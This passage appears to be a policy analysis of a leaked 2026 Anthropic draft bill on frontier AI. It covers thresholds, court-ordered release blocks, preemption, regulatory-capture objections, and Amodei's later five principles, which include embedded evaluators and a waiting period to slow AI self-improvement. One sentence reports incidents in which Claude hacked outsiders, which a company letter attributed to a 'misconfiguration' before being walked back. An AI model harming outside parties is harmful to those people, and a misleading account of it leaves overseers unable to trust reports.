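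The clearest version of this objection came from Mark Neely, a governance adviser in Sydney, who wrote on 23 October that regulated companies tend to "set the bar where the proposer can clear it". In *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026), he also gave Anthropic some credit because he considered a court-enforceable test more useful than voluntary principles. He expected the important choices to be in the definitions, the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent".

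The draft partly confirms Neely's suspicion. Anthropic already publishes a safety framework under California law, and METR's evaluators already work inside the company, so it could meet many of the draft's requirements without changing much. The strict conditions for a blocking order would also protect Anthropic's sales, though they would protect every other developer's too.

At least one publication for investors treated the draft as good news for the industry. On 18 October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic pitches Congress on when Washington could block a frontier AI model* (2026) said that a safety-minded company writing its own rulebook "cuts near-term policy risk for frontier AI". The article was reacting to a social media post by the prediction market Kalshi, and it discussed only the $1 billion threshold, not the alternative of 50 victims. It is weak evidence of what investors in general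 thought, but one would expect the opposite reaction if the draft threatened to smother the industry.

### Whether the rules would keep out competitors

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep new competitors out. This is what Sacks means by regulatory capture. He says Anthropic uses fear of AI to get strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would eliminate startups and open-source models. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, made the same point to the *New York Post* in September: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted that Anthropic's proposals would bring new accusations that the company was trying to lock in its dominance.

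Whether the draft would have this effect depends on which companies would have to comply. The table shows how the draft's computing and revenue tests would apply to four kinds of company, with two other laws for comparison.

| Company | Anthropic's draft | SB 53 | Evaluations under the July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup that sells an app using another company's model | Not covered | Not covered | Not required |
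| Startup with $20 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations | Lower tier | Not covered | Not required |
| Company with $800 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations | Upper tier | Covered as a large developer | Not required |
| Anthropic and its biggest rivals | Upper tier | Covered as large developers | Required |

Most AI startups are like the first company, and the bill would require nothing of them. The capture argument is strongest for the second company, because training a model of that size no longer takes a giant company. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost $14 million at $2 an hour. The second startup could train its model for about $28 million. Reaching California's threshold would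 cost roughly $140 million.

Only the largest developers would have to publish a safety framework, so the startup would not. But press accounts of the draft mention no exemption from outside evaluations for smaller developers. If there is none, two of the cheap evaluations that Larkfield considered, at $800,000 each, would cost the startup 8 per cent of its annual revenue. The same two would cost Larkfield, which earns about $14.6 billion a year, about a hundredth of 1 per cent.

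Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, could also pose a problem. Suppose a startup spends a weekend fine-tuning an open-weight model that another company trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. If the original training counts towards the startup's total, the startup could become a frontier developer without meaning to. Congress could prevent this by counting only the operations that the startup performed itself.

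Other provisions, however, would help small companies. A startup would follow one set of rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports instead of a different set in each state. Self-certification would keep evaluations cheap, which is what Charlie Bullock disliked about it. A company trying to burden its competitors with paperwork would more likely have asked for licensed evaluators and demanding standards.

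Amodei had answered the charge of regulatory capture in August, in a post on X that Kahn described. He said Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors, and pointed to exemptions based on revenue, training costs or a model's capabilities. The draft's upper tier fits that description. Anthropic's annual revenue was running at about $65 billion in August, some 130 times the $500 million threshold. The computing threshold fits less well, because Anthropic chose one that would cover cheaper models than California's does. Congress could keep the low computing threshold and still exempt small developers from the most expensive duties.

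### Whether government should approve AI models

Sacks also objects in principle to federal control over model releases. "They do want a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models," he said on *All-In* in March, as reported by MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group. He called this "excessively heavy-handed". He acknowledged that Anthropic might be motivated by ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors, which weakens his argument about regulatory capture.

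In August he called the idea "a DMV for AI", referring to the US state offices that issue driving licences. He predicted that a regulator would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States against China. He said he and his allies considered frontier AI "too powerful to centralize".

This describes Schiff's MONITOR Act much better than Anthropic's draft, which would not require approval before release and so would not create a queue. The draft would also address part of Sacks's complaint about state regulation by overriding the states' main rules for frontier developers.

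Open-weight developers have a more specific reason to worry. A court could order a company to stop distributing an open-weight model, but it could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded. The Commerce Department would therefore have a strong reason to act before release, when it would be hardest to prove that a disaster was imminent. Still, the draft's high burden of proof would protect these developers better than most of the alternatives in Congress.

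Kahn argued that regulation and competition often coexist. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though big chains probably find its food safety and labour rules easier to follow. He added that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. The restaurant comparison supports his general point, but it is weaker for outside evaluations, which might cost an AI startup a far larger share of its revenue than a kitchen inspection costs a café.

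### Whether the casualty figure was offensive

Tech Times UK did not name the critics who accused technology companies of dictating "acceptable body counts", so the complaint can't be traced to Silicon Valley in particular. Casualty figures had already appeared in AI bills. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill, SB 3444, under which frontier developers would not be liable for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic opposed the bill.

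The accusation of accepting a body count fits the Illinois bill much better than Anthropic's draft. The Illinois bill's figures would have defined harms for which victims could not hold a developer liable, while Anthropic's draft would not change liability rules.

Safety regulators also routinely put a money value on deaths. The US Department of Transportation values each prevented death at roughly $13 million when it decides whether a rule is worth its cost. At that value, 50 deaths come to $650 million, not far from the draft's $1 billion. Pairing 50 deaths with $1 billion is therefore less arbitrary than it looks, but that doesn't justify making the government wait for a threat of that size.

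### The reaction in December

Opponents of regulation found more to object to in Amodei's principles of 30 November than in the draft. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative *National Review*, that Amodei had once again asked the government to impose his own rules on all frontier companies. The magazine said his proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

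Michael Parekh, a technology commentator who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, was more measured. He wrote in *AI* (Parekh, 2026) on 3 December that two of the principles together amounted to "something close to a license to train", since an agency could stop a company from training a model even without an imminent risk. Sacks's objection to requiring permission from Washington therefore fits Amodei's later proposals much better than it fits the leaked draft.

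Parekh also noted that a legal limit on computing would directly reduce demand for chips from Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been at odds with Amodei all year over China and open-source AI. Amodei now preferred limits tied to a model's capabilities, which would not directly reduce that demand.

Hours after Amodei published his principles, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but they proposed no government role or means of enforcement. Brockman was also one of Leading the Future's main funders, and his support for voluntary limits on companies is consistent with funding a campaign against legal ones.

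### Amodei's answer and the fight over SB 1047

Around 6 December Amodei defended his lobbying record, which drew further attacks. He said critics apply the idea of regulatory capture to AI in "basically nonsensical ways", and recalled the industry's hostility to SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

Reporting from the time supports his account of the hostility. SB 1047 would have required a yearly outside audit and incident reports to the state's attorney general. Fortune (2024) reported in August that much of the technology industry called the bill too burdensome. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Critics said it would hurt startups, although it applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A year later, Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, according to KQED.

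Strict safety rules probably don't reliably protect the leading companies, or more of those companies would have wanted them. But the capture argument isn't fully answered, because a rule can help one leading company against the others if that company already does most of what the rule requires. Anthropic would have less to change than a rival that kept evaluators out.

Anthropic's own position on SB 1047 was mixed. In July 2024 it asked the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, for major amendments. It wanted to limit state action before any harm occurred to cases where a developer had failed to write or follow a safety plan, had lied about one, or had created an imminent catastrophic risk. After changes to the bill, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain.

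The word "imminent" would also make the 2026 draft's blocking power very hard to use. Hashim and Mowshowitz saw business interest in this limit too, and Hashim traced it to the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic. But the 2024 letter suggests that Anthropic had preferred a narrow emergency power for at least two years, so the export controls of June 2026 cannot be the only cause.

Amodei's reply works fairly well against Sacks, who says that Anthropic wants rules too strict for its competitors. It does not answer the safety advocates, who say that Anthropic wrote rules too weak to restrain itself. The draft supports the safety advocates' accusation more than Sacks's. It would impose real but limited extra costs on small developers, which Congress could remove with a wider exemption. The conditions on blocking orders would protect the largest companies most, because they have the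 most revenue to lose from a suspension.

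## What Anthropic promised and what it has changed

Cimino gave Anthropic's first detailed answer to its critics on Sunday 18 October, two days after the Politico story. He agreed that parts of the draft could be better, but he promised new wording only on preemption.

### The October statement

Cimino wrote that Anthropic planned "to update our discussion language on preemption" to match the June framework more closely, according to the text Mowshowitz reproduced. The new wording would make clearer that states kept an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. Stanciuc reported that by 20 October the company had told lawmakers about the rewrite.

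Cimino was much less definite about the other subjects. He looked forward to "continuing the dialogue" on blocking orders. He thought it was probably time to look at the thresholds again, and welcomed more dialogue on those too. Anthropic could have kept the 50-person threshold and the imminence test unchanged without breaking its word. For the remaining problems, Cimino pointed to future policy proposals.

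The promise on preemption was also limited. A state law on a lab's capacity to shut down a model would make the company build an off switch and show that it works, but would not let a state court order the company to use it. Nathan Calvin of Encode had complained that the draft took the power to order a shutdown away from state courts and legislatures, and Anthropic could have kept its promise in full without restoring it. Cimino also still wanted common federal standards for disclosing test results and reporting incidents, so the federal ceiling on those subjects would probably have stayed.

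Mowshowitz concluded that Cimino was willing to fix specific problems "on the margin" but did not understand, or at least did not acknowledge, the main problem. He thought the main problem was that Anthropic had asked Congress for such a weak law at all. He considered the promise on preemption better than keeping the text as drafted, but still unacceptable without a strong federal standard. A week later, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) described the draft as stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure that passing it would be better than passing nothing, because it would remove so much state law.

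Within days, Amodei published a long reply to Calvin, who had listed nine things Anthropic had done in the past year that seemed to contradict its talk of caution. The list included the draft bill and a letter to Congress that blamed a "misconfiguration" for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. The company later walked the letter back. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei agreed that the company could have handled both the draft and the letter better and took responsibility. He defended Anthropic's overall record, citing SB 53, costly safeguards against biological weapons and the delayed release of Mythos. He did not yet say what was wrong with the draft.

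### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, about six weeks after the leak, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", which he called "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". He rejected a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits would be great, and he believed companies could build it safely. He wanted a five-part law that would slow the leading companies down but let them keep building.

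SB 53 and similar laws mostly deal with models that a company is about to release. Amodei's proposal would require developers to assess the risks of every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, because keeping a model in-house does not stop it from misbehaving or protect it from thieves. Parekh adds that developers would disclose serious incidents and share the sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.

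Government agencies or third parties they license would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could then block a release or even an internal training run. Amodei asked for a defined administrative process so that officials could not make arbitrary or secret decisions. Under the October draft, evaluators would have certified themselves instead of needing a license.

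Embedded evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Parekh compared them to the examiners the Federal Reserve and other supervisors station in large banks. A company can prepare for a twice-yearly assessment much more easily than for someone who sits in on ordinary meetings and can ask to see last month's test results.

The fourth element is a waiting period before a developer uses a new model to build its successor. The fifth is pacing, under which a qualified agency would stop a company from training or deploying a model that had passed a set level of capability without matching gains in safety and security. In September, Amodei had also considered limiting computing power, but he came to prefer capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer.

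### How the waiting period would work

Amodei wants the waiting period to keep recursive self-improvement slow enough for people to check. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to research better ones. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days for the law, according to a Reuters report that Parekh cites. Anthropic's own trial lasts 14 days, during which its staff may use the new model for safety and security work, but not to make future models more capable.

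If every model must help build the next one, and the law requires a wait of *W* days before a model can start that work, a company can complete at most 365/*W* generations a year, however fast the rest of the work becomes. A 14-day wait allows up to 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait up to 6 and a 90-day wait up to 4.

The wait would make little difference to a company that trains a new frontier model twice a year, but it would matter if AI shortened the work to three weeks. The company could then train about 17 generations a year with no wait, 10 with the 14-day wait in Anthropic's trial, and 3 with the 90-day wait in the proposed law. So the proposed law would still limit very fast development, while Anthropic's trial would only reduce the acceleration.

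Under the rule, the older model can keep doing research during the wait, so work on the successor need not stop. A company might also avoid the wait entirely by releasing a series of small upgrades, none "significantly" more capable than the last. An agency would need a measure of capability that companies could not easily game.

Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Parekh reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei called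 these voluntary steps experiments, so Anthropic could end them, though they have a real commercial cost while they last. They are evidence of how Anthropic builds its models, but the complaint about the draft bill concerned what the company asks of Congress.

### From a ceiling to a floor

On preemption, Amodei went well past Cimino's promise. He wrote that any federal bill, even one containing all five of his principles, "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", and that states should be free "to go further in most areas". In October the company had described preemption as a concession states might make in return for a very strong federal law, but by the end of November its chief executive opposed most preemption even if the federal law was strong.

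The words "primarily" and "most" allow exceptions. Incident reporting is a likely one, since Cimino had singled it out for a common standard and developers would find one deadline easier to meet than several.

Amodei also wrote that a company should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness even if it complied with every AI regulation. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with him about both liability and preemption. Mowshowitz would allow only the narrowest federal override of state laws on frontier safety, but saw room for federal rules to replace state ones on content labels, deepfakes and child safety. The October draft did almost the opposite, leaving child safety to the states and taking much of frontier safety away from them.

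### Bullock's challenge and Amodei's reply

The essay did not satisfy Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who argued that people should judge Anthropic by its actions. Amodei answered him on X late on 6 December, Pacific time. A full Chinese translation of the reply appeared a few hours later in 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026).

Amodei strongly disagreed with Bullock. He said Anthropic would support all five of his principles, with federal law mainly as a floor, and that this would soon be obvious. In his fullest account of the draft, he said some congressional offices had asked for the June framework in legislative form, and he had told his team to go ahead to show that the company was serious about it. He also thought federal legislation now had a chance of being better than pure preemption.

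He said Anthropic should not have packaged the language in a form that looked like a complete bill and that the text was too broad on preemption, and he took the blame for both mistakes. He had not read the text himself. He described it as a quick, practical attempt, not a full push to pass a law. For a full push, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks discussing it with members in Washington, much as he had worked on SB 1047 in 2024. He did not consider the draft even an opening position for negotiating what Congress should pass in 2027.

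The draft's blanks and placeholders partly support his account, since they show that it was unfinished. His account is harder to reconcile with the company's first defence. In October, Bot Mutiny recorded, its spokesperson had presented the bill as a set of "sensible policies" for Congress to act on. That description gave no hint that the chief executive had not seen the text, or that the company did not regard it as a starting point for negotiation. Anthropic tried to limit the blocking power in the draft, and had reportedly done so in the Senate talks as well.

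It is believable that Amodei had not read the draft, which makes him less likely to have personally chosen its weakest provisions. It also means Anthropic sent Congress a proposal for regulating its whole industry without its chief executive checking it.

Amodei also made the broader claim that there is no difference between what Anthropic publishes and what it advocates. The draft is a clear exception because it left out the framework's standards for evaluators. Cimino also promised to bring the preemption language closer to the framework, so the two did not match there either.

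Anthropic's substantial record of lobbying for regulation in the states gives Amodei better evidence. In Massachusetts, it broke with its peers by supporting a bill on outside evaluations, PYMNTS reported before the leak. Amodei said the company had also pushed for bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana, and had played a key part in passing the Illinois law, which he considers the strongest in the country. But the federal draft would have stopped Massachusetts from enforcing the kind of evaluation rule that Anthropic was supporting there.

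### Why Amodei still defends the courts

Amodei made no concessions on the role of judges. He argued that a rule that sounds strict can turn out to be lax. An agency that can block any model for any reason never has to develop a careful procedure, he said, so it may approve models too easily. An agency that must justify its decisions, for instance to a court, tends to be more rigorous. He asked critics not to assume that Anthropic was protecting its profits whenever it made such an argument, since the company also knows from experience how model releases work.

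It is a reasonable argument for making officials give reasons, but it does not show that a dangerous model should stay on sale until a judge has heard them. Officials could stop the model first and explain their decision afterward, as mine inspectors do. Amodei's point also doesn't justify the draft's 50-person threshold or its requirement that the harm be imminent. A judge could review an agency's reasons just as carefully under a lower threshold.

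### What has changed so far

The table compares the leaked draft with Cimino's statement and with the position Amodei had taken by 6 December.

| Disputed provision | Leaked draft | Statement of 18 October | Position by 6 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Federal ceiling | Promise to rewrite, with a role for states in evaluator standards | Federal law mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas |
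| State power to suspend a model | Removed where the reason is catastrophic risk | States may regulate a lab's capacity to shut down a model | No specific position beyond the general preference for a floor |
| Grounds for blocking | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophe of a listed kind | More talks | Safeguards that have not kept up with a model's capabilities |
| Who decides | Federal court, after a petition from Commerce | Federal court, applying a "meaningful standard" | A defined administrative process, which could run through a court |
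| Size of the harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | "Probably time to re-evaluate", with more talks | Capability thresholds, with no new casualty figure |
| Evaluators | Registered and self-certified | Possible state standards, but no mention of licences | Government or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators |
| Updating the rules | New act of Congress | Left to future proposals | A qualified agency to run the capability thresholds, with any wider power to write rules left open |

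Anthropic has moved towards its critics on nearly every row of the table, but the last column comes from an essay and a post on X, and the company has published no replacement text. Seven weeks after Cimino promised to update the preemption language, Amodei was not sure Anthropic would draft any new legislative language. He thought a looser framework might work better, since members of Congress could take pieces of it for their own bills.

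That approach partly answers the complaint about a company drafting its own regulation, since members would write the law themselves. But it also makes Anthropic's position harder to check. The June framework sounded demanding on evaluators, and outsiders learned how little of that was in the draft only because someone leaked it.

Amodei named the packaging and the preemption clause as mistakes. He did not say that the imminence test, the 50-person threshold or self-certification had been wrong, although he proposes something stricter in place of each in his essay. Anthropic's lobbyists could therefore still ask for an imminence test in another bill without contradicting what he has admitted about the draft, though they would be contradicting his essay.

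The bills Anthropic endorses will be better evidence of its position than either document. Amodei said the company would support state and federal bills, or propose amendments to them, depending on how well they fit his principles. All three serious bills in Congress at the start of December leave stronger state laws in force, so Anthropic can show what it means by a floor by endorsing one of them, without drafting its own.

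### Whether criticism caused the change

Anthropic almost certainly made its October promise because of the criticism. On Friday 16 October it defended the text without reservation. By Sunday its head of federal affairs was answering the objections one by one and offering to rewrite the part that had angered state lawmakers and safety advocates. The midterm elections were still more than two weeks away, and nothing else that happened that weekend explains the change nearly as well.

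It explains much less of the November essay. By Amodei's account, his policy team was already turning his ideas about pacing into proposals while it worked on the draft, but the proposals took longer because the ideas were so new. Cimino had said much the same in October, so Amodei does not seem to have invented this explanation afterwards. Amodei had also published his first essay on pacing on 12 September, almost five weeks before the leak. It called for embedded evaluators and for governments and industry to control the pace of AI together, and gave faster progress since about the summer as one of the reasons. In June, Axios reported that he had written that more aggressive regulation might be needed if AI systems became more of a threat. His framework that month already included mandatory testing and a power to block releases.

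So the outline of the five principles existed before anyone outside a few offices had seen the draft. The critics may have had more influence on some of the details. The essay proposes licensed testers, which answers Bullock's main objection, and a blocking power that does not depend on an imminent catastrophe, which answers another. Neither Amodei nor Cimino has credited the critics with these changes. Amodei has a reason not to, since admitting that pressure worked would invite more of it, but the critics also have a reason to claim credit.

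The move from a ceiling to a floor is the hardest change to explain, because the essay came after both the leak and the Democrats' victory on 3 November. Amodei attributed the change to "the urgency of the situation today". But Cimino had defended preemption partly as a concession needed to win votes from members who wanted to constrain regulation, and after the election those members were about to lose control of the legislative schedule. If Anthropic were simply following the votes in Congress, it would have dropped most of its preemption clause at about the same time.

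Other pressures had eased too. In September, the leading AI companies had signed a White House accord that encouraged embedded evaluators. OpenAI disclosed on the day of Amodei's essay that it had paused training of its most capable models that month, which made Anthropic less likely to fall behind if it slowed down. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before the essay, and Parekh, citing Reuters, reported that its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the essay appeared.

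Judging by the order of events, criticism probably started Anthropic's retreat on preemption, and the election made it much easier to go further. Before the election, while under attack, Anthropic offered the states a role in two areas but kept its federal ceiling on state rules in the others. It accepted a general floor, which states could exceed, only after the election had made a ceiling both harder to obtain and less useful for winning votes.
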